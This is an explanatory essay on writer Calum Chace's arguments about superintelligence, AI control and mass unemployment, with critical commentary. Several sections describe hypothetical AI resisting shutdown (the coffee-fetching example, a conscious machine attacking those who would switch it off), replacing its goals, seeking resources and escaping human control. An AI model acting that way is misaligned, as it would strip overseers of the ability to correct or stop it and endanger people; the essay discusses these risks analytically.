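# Calum Chace on surviving superintelligence and the economic singularity

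## Who is Calum Chace, and how did he come to write about AI?

Calum Chace is a British writer and speaker on artificial intelligence (AI). He left business in 2012 after a thirty-year career, and has since published two novels and several non-fiction books about what very capable machines might do to human society. He argues that two upheavals are coming. One is what he calls the economic singularity, in which machines take over nearly all the work people now do for pay. The other is the technological singularity, in which machines become far more intelligent than people. He thinks humanity could do very well out of both if it prepares.

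### From business to books

Chace read philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford from 1978 to 1981 and then worked for two years as a journalist at the BBC. According to the speaker bureau biography JLA's *Calum Chace*, he next worked in sales and marketing for the oil company BP in Britain and the United Arab Emirates, then in consulting, first at AMR and later at KPMG, where he became a director overseeing media and commercial intelligence. Between marketing and consulting he took an MBA at Cranfield School of Management. He spent his last years in business as a commercial director and chief executive, including a period running a technology startup. During his business career, he also wrote occasional pieces for the *Financial Times* and co-wrote *The Internet Start-Up Bible*, which Random House published in 2000.

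The Lifeboat Foundation's *Calum Chace, MBA* describes him as retiring in 2012, although he continued to chair and coach growing companies. His interest in AI began much earlier, through science fiction. According to the biography accompanying podcaster Nikola Danaylov's interview with him, *Calum Chace on Surviving AI* (Danaylov, 2016), he read science fiction from early boyhood and decided at Oxford that it was "philosophy in fancy dress", a phrase that recurs in most of his profiles. He still tends to argue as a science fiction writer does, from an image or an imagined case.

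Chace's first novel came out at about the same time as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the dangers of advanced AI to a wide readership. Chace (2015) recalled in *Two Singularities* that before Bostrom's book, many people were wary of the word "singularity" because it suggested a naive faith that technology would solve everything, and some mocked it as "rapture for nerds". Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates read the book before publication and spoke publicly about the threat. Chace decided that the word had become respectable enough to use, and that there was room for a second singularity.

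### What he means by his terms

Chace uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean an AI that can do everything the human mind can do at least as well as an adult human. He contrasts it with narrow AI, which does one kind of task. He gave an example in 2015, recorded in the writer Derek Sivers's reading notes, *Surviving AI*, on sive.rs: a machine that has learned snakes and ladders must forget it in order to learn ludo. The example is dated, since a single language model now handles a huge variety of tasks, but the distinction is still useful.

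Superintelligence is an AI far more capable than the most capable human in every kind of thinking. Chace wrote the article *The Four Cs* shortly after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model in March 2023. To show what superintelligence would mean, he compares our position with that of chimpanzees, the second smartest species on the planet. There are fewer than half a million chimpanzees and eight billion humans, and chimpanzees have no say in the decisions that determine whether they survive.

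The technological singularity is the moment when the first AGI becomes a superintelligence and starts to change the world on a scale and at a speed that people without enhanced minds cannot follow. The term "singularity" comes from mathematics and physics, where it means a point at which a quantity becomes infinite and the normal rules stop working, such as the centre of a black hole. In a *Forbes* column, Chace (2025) credits the computing pioneer John von Neumann with first applying the word to human affairs, in the 1950s, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil with popularising it.

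Chace's definition of the economic singularity has changed slightly. In the 2015 essay, mass unemployment was part of it, but he called it a singularity because capitalism and liberal democracy might stop working and nobody could say what should replace them. The 2025 column defines it as the moment when the vast majority of humans no longer have any jobs. A country that lost most of its jobs but kept its economic system going with taxes and transfers would have gone through the economic singularity by the 2025 definition, but arguably not by the 2015 one.

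Chace says he coined the term "economic singularity". David Wood, a futurist who co-hosts a podcast with him, also credits him in *Disbelieve, accept, resist, steer, simplify or enhance* (2024), a post on Wood's blog dw2. Wood is a close colleague, so this is weak corroboration, but Chace was certainly using the phrase in print by September 2015. He has always expected the economic singularity to come before the technological one, but the gap he predicts has shrunk. In 2015 he expected it to come "well before" superintelligence, and by 2025 he expected a few years between them.

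### The stadium

Both predictions depend on exponential growth, meaning growth by repeated doubling, and Chace thinks most people have no feel for it. *The Four Cs* illustrates it with a watertight football stadium. The referee puts one drop of water on the pitch, two drops a minute later, four the minute after, and so on. The stadium is full after 49 minutes.

Working backwards shows why this surprises people. If the water doubles every minute, the share of the stadium under water at minute *t* is 2 to the power (*t* − 49). At 48 minutes the stadium is half full. At 45 minutes it has four doublings still to go, so it is one sixteenth full, or 6.25 per cent, which Chace gives as 7. At 42 minutes the figure is below one per cent. Spectators in the back row who notice something odd at minute 45 have four minutes left. (The 49 depends on the size of the drop and of the stadium. The sixteenth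 does not.)

The arithmetic is correct, but it shows only what happens if something keeps doubling. As evidence that AI is on such a curve, Chace points to the growth of data and to the amount of computing power that $1,000 buys, which has grown exponentially for decades. Both are inputs, and the stadium example doesn't show how much ability a machine gains each time they double.

In the 2025 column, Chace goes further and calls the improvement of machines "faster-than-exponential" because better algorithms compound the gains from better chips. Taken literally, this does not follow, because if chips and algorithms each improve exponentially, their combined improvement is also exponential, with a shorter doubling time. Growth is faster than exponential only if the doubling time keeps shrinking.

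### The books

In order of publication, his books on AI are:

- *Pandora's Brain* (2014), a thriller about a student and the race to build the first conscious machine.
- *Surviving AI* (2015), on whether humanity can come through the arrival of superintelligence.
- *The Economic Singularity* (2016), on the prospect that machines will leave most people without paid work.
- *Artificial Intelligence and the Two Singularities* (2018), which treats both subjects in one volume.
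- *Stories from 2045* (2019), a collection he edited of short stories by members of the Economic Singularity Foundation, a think tank he co-founded.
- *Pandora's Oracle* (2021), the sequel to the first novel.
- *Perspectives on Machine Consciousness* (2026), essays that he edited with Ted Lappas, head of technology at Conscium, the AI safety company that Chace co-founded in 2024.

*Surviving AI* and *The Economic Singularity* both reached third editions in 2020. The second book's subtitle changed from *Artificial Intelligence and the Death of Capitalism* to the more optimistic *Artificial Intelligence and Fully Automated Luxury Capitalism*. Both books and the novels carry the imprint Three Cs, and the Lifeboat Foundation lists Chace as the founder of 3Cs Limited, so he seems to have published them himself. The academic publisher Taylor & Francis published the 2018 and 2026 volumes.

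### The two novels

Sources differ on when Chace's novel *Pandora's Brain* was published. According to the author's note beneath his September 2015 essay, he published it "earlier this year". His own later account, *Free review copies of Pandora's Oracle*, gives 2014, and Goodreads gives 4 February 2014. The 2014 date is better supported. A relaunch in early 2015 would explain the discrepancy, but that is a guess.

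The hero is Matt, a shy student who discovers that his father, who has recently died, took part in research that could make a conscious machine possible. *Pandora's Oracle*, Chace's page on the two novels, describes two groups that are after the machine, one led by a Russian billionaire and the other backed by the US military. Matt's questions get him kidnapped, and a rescue at sea and a series of murders follow. He learns that machine intelligence could bring immortality and godlike understanding, or immediate extinction "or worse". A decision by the UN General Assembly then forces him to make a choice, which sets off the final twist.

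The sequel explains that the twist left Matt's mind inside a supercomputer. This is called mind uploading, which means copying a person's mind into a computer so that it continues there. Before he can reach a fraction of his potential, a group within the US intelligence services captures his mind and effectively freezes it. A couple of years later, the same people need his help against a threat to all of humanity, and he agrees but has plans of his own.

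Chace bills the pair as thrillers about the first superintelligence, which the story reaches through a student whose mind has superhuman potential. The novelist William Hertling, in a review quoted on Chace's page for *Pandora's Brain*, lists a "hard takeoff" among the book's elements, meaning a very rapid jump from human-level AI to superintelligence. A calculation in *Surviving AI* makes such a jump look plausible for an uploaded mind. According to the account of the argument on sive.rs, signals travel along neurons at about 100 metres per second and through computers at about 200 million, so an emulated brain could run two million times faster than the original. This figure is better read as an upper limit than as a forecast, because it compares signal speeds and leaves out how much computation each step of thought requires.

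Several of Chace's later ideas already appear in the novels. The best and worst outcomes are presented together, and the people fighting over the machine are at least as dangerous as the machine. The plot also implies a limit on control, because the agency can keep Matt frozen only as long as it does not need him. In *The Four Cs*, Chace doubts that people could control a superintelligence permanently, and he calls merging with it, probably by uploading, our most hopeful future. In that article a superintelligence comes first and people join it if it lets them, whereas in the novels a person is part of it from the start. His summaries of the two plots do not mention paid work, the other half of his thinking.

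Chace drafted the sequel the year after the first book, but he disliked it, put it away and concluded that he was probably a non-fiction writer. Some years later a writing coach took him through a complete rewrite, chapter by chapter, and *Pandora's Oracle* came out in February 2021.

### Podcast, columns and talks

Chace and Wood launched the London Futurists Podcast in August 2022. Wood chairs London Futurists, a discussion group, and helped found the smartphone software company Symbian in 1998. In the opening episode, *Why this podcast?*, they aimed to be excited by technology but realistic about it, and also discussed why new technologies often spread slowly.

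Chace's home page, *The AI Guy*, describes the programme as a weekly half-hour discussion, but it had reached 137 episodes by October 2026, or about one every eleven days. The episode list at London Futurists shows a wide range of guests, including Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone; Holly Elmore, who campaigns to pause AI development; the economists Carl Benedikt Frey and Steve Keen; and people who work on hydrogen cars and cold fusion. In 2026 the hosts turned to economics, and in most of that year's episodes they discuss how people would live if AI did the jobs. Some guests are colleagues. When the founders of Conscium came on, London Futurists' *Introducing Conscium* disclosed that Chace was the company's chief marketing officer and that Wood sat on its advisory board.

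The hosts sometimes disagree. In episode 11 Chace listed luck, safety engineering and merging with the machines as three ways people hope to avoid an AI disaster. Wood offered a fourth from his book *The Singularity Principles*, where he argues that engineering needs support from economic incentives, law and political oversight. Wood wrote in *Four options for avoiding an AI cataclysm* (2022) that Chace was not persuaded.

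His *Forbes* columns are short and written to be memorable. In the September 2025 column, he groups common mistakes about the economic singularity under five words beginning with A and admits to a weakness for alliteration.

The talks have the widest reach, with more than 150 in 20 countries over a decade. *Calum Chace*, from the bureau Speakers Associates, includes testimonials from Barclays, PwC, Procter & Gamble and the Royal College of Defence Studies, among other clients. SpeakerHub's *Calum Chace* outlines his standard keynote, "Artificial intelligence and the two singularities". He begins by congratulating the audience on living at the best time ever. He then covers what AI has achieved and promises, the economic singularity (under the heading "joblessness and the leisure society") and superintelligence, and closes by saying that this is humanity's most important century.

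Chace's material for company boards is more practical. Speakers Associates advertises that leaders who treat AI as a single trend are confusing two separate problems, and that firms should include mass unemployment in their planning rather than leave it to the next generation. This is sales copy, but it matches what he writes under his own name. Some of his other topics follow market demand, and JLA also offers him as a speaker on how companies can make money in the metaverse.

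## Does Chace think people can survive superintelligence?

Chace thinks people could survive superintelligence and might do wonderfully well out of it. But he doubts that anyone can prevent it or control it, so he expects it to decide what happens to us. In the future he hopes for, people merge with it and stop being human. He was more confident that people could influence the outcome in 2015, when he published *Surviving AI*.

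### The argument of *Surviving AI*

Chace asks whether people can build an AGI, when they might do it, and whether it will be safe. His answer to the first question, according to the reading notes on sive.rs, is "probably, as long as we don't go extinct first". He explains why in *Superintelligence*, an undated essay promoting the book (unrelated to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*). The human brain proves that ordinary matter can produce general intelligence when arranged in the right way. Evolution managed this slowly, wastefully and without aiming at it, so scientists, who work faster and on purpose, should be able to do it too. They don't have to copy the brain. People failed to fly while they imitated birds, but aircraft now fly further and faster than birds, although nobody fully understands how birds fly.

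Copying the brain remains a fallback. Researchers would slice one very thinly, map how its neurons connect and rebuild the network in a computer. In *The best books on Artificial Intelligence*, a November 2015 interview with the editor Sophie Roell, Chace said this had turned out to be harder than people first thought, because each of the brain's 85 billion neurons works like a small computer. He had seen an estimate that a brain performs 10²¹ operations a second, and thought computers would eventually be able to handle that.

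Chace accepts that the brain shows AGI is possible but not how long it will take to build. He thinks the argument that AGI might take centuries is much stronger than the argument that it can never happen.

He expects an AGI to keep improving because engineers can upgrade machines but not people. In an interview for the Mixed Migration Review (2019), he assumed that machines double in speed every 18 months, which he said makes them 128 times faster in ten years (it would take ten and a half) and a million times faster in thirty. He also guessed, in the undated essay, that an AGI would become a superintelligence within weeks or months. Faster chips can't explain that, because at one doubling every 18 months a machine gains about 4 per cent in speed in a month and 26 per cent in six. The guess only makes sense if the AGI redesigns itself, and the doubling of computer speeds is no evidence that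 it could.

A superintelligence could harm people without hating them if it had a goal that conflicted with their survival. Chace borrows Bostrom's deliberately absurd example in which a paperclip manufacturer tells an AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and the AI notices that human bodies contain usable atoms. He also cites King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and so killed his family and ruined his food. People can live only within a narrow range of conditions, including the right mix of gases in the air, so most large changes to the planet would be bad for them.

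Chace thinks it is very hard to give a superintelligence a safe goal. If the goal were "Make all humans happy", the machine might put each of us in a straitjacket inside a small coffin, feed us through a drip and stimulate the pleasure centres of our brains for ever. We would all be happy, but humanity would effectively be over. Telling it to improve human wellbeing is no better, because people disagree about what wellbeing is and most of us want things that conflict. A machine with an incoherent goal might freeze, change the goal or do something perverse. One problem he sees with the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people, is that a robot would never finish calculating all the future consequences of an action.

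A superintelligence would probably know that nobody wanted the coffins, but it might not care what people meant. Chace also says the machine might think about its goals and replace them with ones it prefers, a problem that better wording could not solve.

### Why he expects a very good or a very bad outcome

Chace told Roell that AI would probably be "either very, very good for us or very, very bad". He illustrated this with the strange attractor, which in chaos theory is a pattern that a system keeps settling into. He thinks an extreme outcome is likely because a superintelligence would be so powerful. One that liked people could end poverty, war and ageing, while one that was indifferent could remove the oxygen from the air.

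That is plausible for a machine that sets out to remake the world, but less so for one that mostly ignores us. Chace himself compares us to chimpanzees, and sharing the planet with humans has brought them neither paradise nor extinction. Several superintelligences with different goals might also produce an outcome in between, and Chace said in 2019 that a second could soon follow the first. His podcast co-host David Wood thinks it naive to rely on rival machines to keep each other in check, since each might fear an attack and strike first.

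In 2015, Chace was reasonably hopeful that people would survive superintelligence because he thought the outcome would depend "largely" on us. In answers he wrote for a New York think tank after co-founding Conscium, he still expects a "binary event", but says the machines will very probably determine the outcome.

### Could people stop it?

In 2023 Chace listed four things that might happen, the four Cs: cease, control, catastrophe and consent. Cease means that everyone in the world obeys a permanent ban on developing advanced AI. Chace thinks the West and China, where almost all such work was then happening, might manage to impose one. But computing keeps getting cheaper, and he does not believe that rogue states, the Mafia and errant billionaires would all hold back forever. In the earlier essay he also said that nobody can tell in advance which research will lead to AGI, and that banning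 all research that might lead to it would do immense harm.

He and Wood debated the list in two podcast episodes in June 2023. The published summaries give the points they covered but not who made each one. In London Futurists' *The 4 Cs of Superintelligence* (2023), they discussed why a halt had come to seem more credible than a few years earlier, and dictators who gave up dangerous weapons or decided not to acquire them.

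On his blog, dw2, Wood called in November 2024 for an international agreement to pause any work that could lead to superintelligence until it is clear how to make it safe. He thinks a pause could last longer than sceptics expect, because narrow AI could help inspectors monitor developers, and fewer people would want to build an unsafe superintelligence once they understood the danger. Meanwhile, he argues, AI that serves as a passive tool could still deliver most of the benefits. But he concedes part of Chace's point. Earlier that year, he wrote on dw2 that better designs and easier manufacturing would eventually defeat limits on hardware, though the limits would buy time.

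Chace is probably right that humanity can't refrain from building superintelligence for ever, but Wood's pause only has to last until researchers know how to make it safe. The case for attempting a pause depends on whether they could ever learn how. If nobody can control a superintelligence, as Chace believes, a pause mostly postpones the problem.

Chace does want governments to act. His late 2023 essay *Government regulation of AI is like pressing a big red danger button* is friendlier to regulation than its title suggests. In it, he asks readers to imagine a button that would give the whole human race long, healthy and prosperous lives, but that also carries a 2 to 25 per cent chance of extinction within five to ten years. When he puts this to audiences, a few people say they would press it, most say they would not, and a surprising number have no opinion. He suspects those with no opinion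 don't think the question is serious.

Chace believes that AI developers are heading towards pressing the button while the public hardly notices. He thinks people have little power to steer technology but more freedom to adapt their institutions to it, including through regulation. He doesn't propose specific rules, and mostly wants politicians and voters to learn about AI. The thought experiment leaves out the option Wood favours, which is pressing the button later, when the odds are better. Chace does not appear to have commented publicly on the 2026 calls to slow AI development.

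### Could an ant control a human?

Control, the second C, means constraining machines that are much smarter than us and still getting smarter, for as long as they exist. Chace wishes the researchers well but finds this implausible, and asks how an ant could control a human. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *From Peak Horse to Peak Human*, he called the chances "pretty slim".

But ants had no part in designing humans, whereas engineers choose what a machine learns from and what behaviour its training rewards. They can also test it and switch it off while it is still weak.

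But making something does not guarantee lasting control over it. Mindplex's *Conscious AI* (2025), an article that appears to be Wood's, mentions people who choose not to have children despite the drive to reproduce that evolution gave them. The parallel is imperfect, because engineers can plan ahead and check their work, while evolution involves no planning or checking. Still, Chace is talking about control that never fails, and a design mistake could surface at any point, however far in the future. The ant comparison seems fair as a warning against trying to confine a superintelligence that wants to escape, but it is much weaker evidence about whether engineers could build one that doesn't want to.

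If people did keep a superintelligence subservient, it might also never produce much of what they wanted it for. Something similar happens in the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer's thought experiment about humans aligned to ants. In one of its stories, the humans never develop science.

The podcast hosts also discussed building a superintelligence with no will of its own. According to the summary, this is one answer to the problem that a machine with a will seems impossible to control. But a machine with even a modest goal may develop others. For example, a machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't fetch coffee if it is off. Somebody might also add a will later, hoping to make the machine perform better.

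Wood takes the first difficulty seriously. In *The Oligarch Control Problem*, published on his blog dw2 in 2025, he argued that a superintelligence with any goal will try to preserve itself and acquire resources. The passive AI he wants to rely on therefore stays below superintelligence. He agrees with Chace that people could not control a superintelligence, and concludes that nobody should build one until they are sure it will respect human flourishing.

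The four Cs don't obviously cover a machine that cares about people because its makers designed it to. Such a machine doesn't fit under control, because nobody is constraining it, or under consent, which Chace describes as the machine's own decision. Yet building a machine like this used to be his main hope. In the undated essay, he described "Friendly AI", the project of making AI safe for humans, as a hard problem that "we can and must solve". In 2019 he said that humanity's biggest job this century was to make sure the first superintelligence likes and understands us.

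### Catastrophe and consent

Chace calls catastrophe a genuine risk, but he argues that nobody knows what a superintelligence will think or want, so he rejects the view that catastrophe is almost inevitable. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, are much gloomier. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on the book's website, they write that if people rush to build smarter-than-human AI, it will most likely consume the Earth for resources and wipe us out. They don't claim certainty, and they compare their title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison.

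So the disagreement is about how likely catastrophe is, and not knowing the machine's goals doesn't settle that. If it could have almost any goal, and few of the possible goals are compatible with human life, the odds look bad. Chace similarly wrote in the undated essay that bad outcomes are more probable than good ones, other things being equal. His only counterpoints were that we might be lucky, or that the universe might for some reason favour a good result.

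A catastrophe could also happen by accident, without a decision to kill anyone. In *Catastrophe and consent*, the second London Futurists episode, the hosts' examples include the automated control system that caused two fatal Boeing 737 Max crashes, and the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, who used his own judgement in 1983 when an automated system reported incoming nuclear missiles.

Consent is the outcome in which a superintelligence decides that people are harmless and have some value, and perhaps helps them flourish. In Chace's most hopeful version, people merge with it by uploading their minds, and live for as long as they like with "unimaginable powers of understanding and enjoyment". In 2019 he said that joining the machine was probably the only survivable option, because otherwise people would grow depressed at their own puniness as they watched a god evolve.

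According to the notes on sive.rs, Elon Musk thinks humans must at least partly merge with machines to stop them from getting much smarter than us. Chace expects superintelligence to come first, because he thinks people will probably need its help to develop the technology for merging, and by then they would also need its permission.

### When he expects it

In *Forecasts should specify the timeframe*, Chace proposed, "with no superfluous humility", Calum's Rule, which is that forecasts should state the period they cover. He believes that many arguments about superintelligence are really about timing. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, but he also said that there could be killer robots in the far future. Oren Etzioni, another AI researcher, called superintelligence "beyond the foreseeable horizon" because most respondents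 to a survey put it at least 25 years away, a period that Chace does not consider long.

The rule would clear up some disputes but not all. In the button essay, Chace lists experts who disagree about what superintelligence will do, no matter when it arrives. Some expect paradise, some expect doom, and others, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, think people can tame it in advance.

His early forecasts follow Calum's Rule. In November 2015 he thought AGI might arrive in four to eight decades, between 2055 and 2095. His best guess in the undated essay was the second half of this century. In 2019 he put superintelligence "perhaps in 70 years", or about 2089. By late 2023 he was saying that someone would develop it "in some decades or years" if progress continued at a similar rate. That forecast is clearly sooner, but so vague that it hardly satisfies the rule.

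### Would a conscious superintelligence be safer?

In recent years Chace has looked for ways to make consent more likely, and the main one he has found is consciousness. He defines it roughly as "the experience of experiencing". He also borrows a test from the 1974 paper "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?", under which a being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being. Chace credits the paper to the philosopher Ned Block, but Thomas Nagel wrote it.

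He doesn't think a machine must be conscious to be dangerous. His argument is that a conscious one would be less dangerous, and it goes roughly like this:

1. A superintelligence will probably form its own preferences, and they will prevail over ours.
2. People matter morally because they are conscious.
3. A machine that is not conscious could understand this only in an abstract way, while a conscious one would understand it from its own experience.
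4. A machine that understood it from experience would have empathy, and would be less willing to harm us.

The third step has some support from philosophers. Vinding argues in *Consciousness* that someone must know what suffering is like to understand what the word refers to, and so to think about ethics in an informed way.

The fourth step is weaker. Mindplex includes the objection that humans are conscious and still regularly slaughter other sentient beings. Chace says that people respect animals more the more conscious they seem, so a builder who would destroy an anthill would hesitate if it were full of cats. That is true of cats, but people also eat pigs, so understanding that another creature can suffer doesn't by itself produce the wish to spare it.

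Consciousness could also bring new dangers. A machine that could feel panic might do something desperate, and one that valued its own existence might attack anyone who threatened to switch it off. Chace claims only that nudging machines towards consciousness could improve our odds, and the objection about animals does not rule that out. But he has not shown that the gain in empathy would outweigh the added risks.

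Chace also worries about what Bostrom called "mind crime", which means imprisoning, hurting or killing minds that exist only in computers. People are likely to build billions of AI agents. Chace thinks that if those agents were conscious and nobody noticed, our treatment of them could become the worst atrocity humans have ever committed. This worry is in tension with his safety argument, because making machines conscious for our protection would create beings that we might then mistreat.

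### Conscium and the doubts about conscious machines

Chace's company, Conscium, is bringing together computer scientists, neuroscientists and philosophers to agree on markers of consciousness. It also wants a consensus on whether anyone should build conscious machines. In February 2025 it backed an open letter that warned AI systems might one day suffer and called for responsible research into whether they can. PRISM, the Partnership for Research Into Sentient Machines, is a related non-profit.

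Until experts agree on markers of consciousness, Chace suggests using a longer version of the Turing Test, in which human judges question a machine. If the machine convinced a panel of sophisticated judges over several days that it was conscious, he thinks we would have to accept that it was. This seems too low a standard, because language models learn from vast amounts of human writing about inner life and might talk convincingly about feelings without having any.

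*Perspectives on Machine Consciousness*, which Chace and Lappas edited, presents several views. Its 26 chapters include "The Evidence for AI Consciousness Today" and "The Case against Deploying Conscious-seeming AIs", and the last before the closing manifesto is "Should the First Superintelligence be Conscious?" In his answers to the think tank, Chace reported a broad consensus that no current AI was conscious. According to the publisher's description of the book, however, even some leading developers cannot be sure that today's models are not sentient.

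The neuroscientist Anil Seth, who is on Conscium's advisory board, is one of the main sceptics about machine consciousness. He doubts that computation is enough for consciousness, and suspects that consciousness depends on being alive. On this view, a computer could simulate a brain in perfect detail without feeling anything, just as simulating a storm doesn't make anyone wet. Chace is agnostic about whether machines will become conscious, but he is not persuaded that they can't just because evolution did not produce them.

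Much of Chace's hope depends on Seth being wrong. If computation can't produce consciousness, no superintelligence running on ordinary computers could feel empathy for us. Uploading would also fail, because the copy might talk and remember exactly as the person did, but it wouldn't be conscious and so couldn't enjoy the long life that Chace looks forward to.

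## Why does Chace expect most people to lose paid work?

Chace expects most people to lose paid work because he thinks machines will eventually do everything people can do for money, and do it cheaper, better and faster. In *The Economic Singularity*, an article announcing his book of the same name, Chace (2016) said this would happen "in the next few decades". He accepts that people have been automating work for centuries and there are still plenty of jobs, which is the standard objection to his view. He thinks automation will go on creating new jobs, but that machines will do those too.

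Chace claims to have coined the term "economic singularity", but this is hard to settle. In September 2015, the month Chace's essay on the two singularities appeared, the economist William Nordhaus used the term differently in a working paper, to mean runaway economic growth driven by computing. Zhou (2026), in *The Economic Singularity*, credits the American political scientist Steven Hill, who applied it to the gig economy. Chace may well have come up with the phrase independently, but others were using it at about the same time.

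### Why automation has created jobs so far

In an essay on his website, Chace describes two effects of automation. The substitutive effect is that machines replace workers, as automated pumps replaced petrol pump attendants. The complementary effect is that automation makes production cheaper, which makes the economy richer, so people buy more and employers hire workers to meet the demand. Chace first wrote in 1980 about the danger of running out of jobs, and he admits he underestimated the complementary effect.

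Chace told the podcast host Marissa Geist (2024) that 80 per cent of American workers were on farms in 1800, 40 per cent in 1900 and about 1 per cent today. The descendants of those farm workers found other jobs.

The economist Brian Albrecht makes a similar distinction between substitution and scale effects in *You are not a horse*, and says demand for labour depends on which is larger. Suppose a law firm writes 100 contracts a year and each takes ten hours of human work, or 1,000 hours in all. Software cuts the human work to five hours per contract, and the price falls. If clients order 150 contracts, the firm needs only 750 hours and its lawyers lose work. If they order 250, it needs 1,250 hours and has to hire.

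Chace considers what happens as the time people spend on each contract approaches zero. At six minutes per contract, the firm would need 10,000 contracts to keep its lawyers busy, and at zero minutes no number would be enough. Clients could spend the money they save on other things, but that creates no jobs for people if machines do that work too.

Many economists accept a version of this. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) says that in every standard model of automation and growth, workers' share of income falls towards zero if automation goes far enough. It compares this to Italians earning less than the rest of the world combined. Italians are not poor, though, and workers could also live well on a small share of a huge economy.

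For most people to lose paid work, machines must also be cheaper than people at every task, not just better. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary still hires one to have more time for surgery. If machine time were scarce, people would still be paid for the tasks that machines were too valuable to do. But those tasks might not pay enough to live on, roughly as horses' work stopped covering the cost of their keep.

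### What happened to the horses

Chace's favourite example of technological unemployment is the American horse. In *The Four Cs*, he says that 21.5 million horses worked in America in 1915, mostly pulling vehicles, and that the country has 2 million horses today. The comparison goes back to the economist Wassily Leontief. According to the magazine Commonweal, cutting the horses' oat rations might have delayed the tractors but would not have stopped them. Horses could still pull, but their work was no longer worth the cost of keeping them.

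Most economists dismissed Leontief's argument, and the obvious objection is that people can retrain for all kinds of jobs, whereas horses can only pull and carry. Chace answers that people were able to move to other work because they could think as well as lift, and that machines are now taking over the thinking. This is a good answer if machines learn to do nearly all of it, but the comparison with horses doesn't show that they will.

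Chace also rejects the idea that creativity and empathy will keep us employed. He says most people aren't especially creative at work, and that machines can already combine ideas in new ways. He says they can also fake empathy, citing Paro, a robotic baby seal that many patients adore. Some customers will still want a person. Chace accepts that a rich employer might prefer a human butler for the prestige, but he doesn't think we would want many jobs like that.

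He also doubts that people will invent enough new kinds of work. In 2016 he wrote that 90 per cent of Americans were doing jobs that already existed in 1900. But this also weakens his argument, because it means that most of the people who left farming, or their descendants, went into occupations that already existed. An economy can absorb displaced workers without new occupations, as long as the old ones still need people.

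### Does more computing power mean fewer jobs?

The book's argument has three premises, which the economist Robin Hanson quotes in a review on his blog:

1. It is possible to automate the mental and manual tasks that make up our jobs.
2. Machines are approaching or overtaking our ability to handle images and natural language.
3. Machine intelligence is improving exponentially, and will continue to improve very fast even if the rate slows a little.

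Chace says that anyone who accepts all three premises must accept that mass unemployment within a few decades is at least possible. The second premise was bold in 2016 and is now clearly right. He bases the third on the growth of computing power. The forecast he gave the Mixed Migration Review in 2019 rests on Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip keeps doubling. Chace says the law came to mean a doubling every 18 months. The table compares his figures for how much more powerful machines will become with the exact ones.

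| Years | Doublings | Exact multiple | Chace's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.7 | 102 | 128 |
| 20 | 13.3 | 10,321 | 8,000 |
| 30 | 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,000,000 |

He seems to have rounded to seven and thirteen doublings, which is harmless. But when he applies the figures to jobs, he writes as if computing power and capability were the same thing. In the essay on the substitutive effect, he admits there is "no straight-line correlation" between computing power and the ability to do human tasks, yet a few paragraphs later he says that machines will be a million times "more capable" in three decades.

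If computing power had also doubled every 18 months over the previous thirty years, the machines of 2019 would have been a million times more powerful than those of 1989. Yet most people who wanted jobs in 2019 still had them. In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, the economist John Quiggin (2026) points out that information technology's share of the economy has stayed broadly constant for decades. Computing became much cheaper, but people bought much more of it, which roughly offset the fall in price.

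More computing power makes it cheaper to train and run AI, so it is some evidence that machines will be able to do more jobs, but we can't infer from it how many more or when.

### Hanson's review

Hanson agrees that this time could be different, but he doesn't think Chace has shown that it is. He says Chace's main evidence is impressive demonstrations, and that people cited the same kind of evidence in every earlier automation boom. He also asks why the three premises couldn't have been true for centuries. Automating our jobs may always have been possible, and machines may have been approaching our abilities exponentially all along, with centuries still to go. According to Chace's book, Hanson expects machines to put most people out of work eventually, but probably not for centuries.

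Hanson adds that exponential progress is compatible with a fairly steady rate of job loss. Suppose machines must double in power to automate each further 1 per cent of jobs. If their power doubles every 18 months, they take over another 1 per cent of jobs in that time. After thirty years they are a million times more powerful and have taken 20 per cent of jobs. If each doubling instead automated another 5 per cent, they would have taken all jobs by then. Computing power grows at the same rate in both cases, so we can't predict job losses from that rate alone.

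Hanson's last objection is to Chace's claim that mass unemployment would shrink the economy because people without wages can't buy things. He replies that an economy can do well if average demand grows, even if median demand falls. For example, suppose ten households each spend 10, for a total of 100. If nine of them later spend 5 and the tenth spends 105, the total rises to 150, but the median household's spending halves. Hanson accepts that this might be lamentable and cause political trouble, but says that markets could cope.

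He seems to be right, provided the rich household spends or invests its money. Chace still makes the same mistake in his 2025 *Forbes* column, where he says oligarchs who let everyone else starve would find their machines useless for lack of customers. The oligarchs could be each other's customers. Mass unemployment could therefore be a disaster for most people without hurting the owners of the machines, which makes it more worrying than Chace suggests.

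### The bet on common sense

Chace reported in his book that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton expected machines to show common sense within a decade. Hanson offered to bet $5,000 against Chace's $100 that AI would not reach "full human level" common sense in that time.

Chace accepted the bet. He and Hanson set the deadline at 23 July 2026 and appointed David Wood as judge so that they wouldn't have to agree on a definition. Chace called Wood impartial, though the two have since become podcast partners. At those odds, Hanson would make money on average only if Chace's chance of winning was below about 2 per cent, so Chace could sensibly take the bet even if he thought Hinton was probably wrong. In *Common sense in artificial intelligence… by 2026?*, the computer scientist Daniel Lemire (2016) said he would back Chace at 50 to 1, although he thought nobody yet had any idea how to give machines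 common sense.

Wood does not appear to have announced a verdict, and the right one depends on the wording of the bet. Chace leaves out "full human level" in his account of it. He describes common sense as a mental model of the world that lets you predict what will happen if someone does something, and says this falls a long way short of AGI. His example, borrowed from Murray Shanahan of Imperial College, is someone throwing a chair from a stage into the audience. A person knows that people will raise their hands to protect themselves, and that there will probably be some damage and upset. The leading language models of late 2026 can easily work that out, so Chace should win on his own wording.

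He should probably lose on Hanson's. *The economic singularity discussion paper and questions*, published on Chace's website in mid-2026, says AIs are not yet reliable enough to take our jobs, mainly because they still lack common sense. In the paper's fictional scenario, models with as much common sense as an adult don't arrive until 2033.

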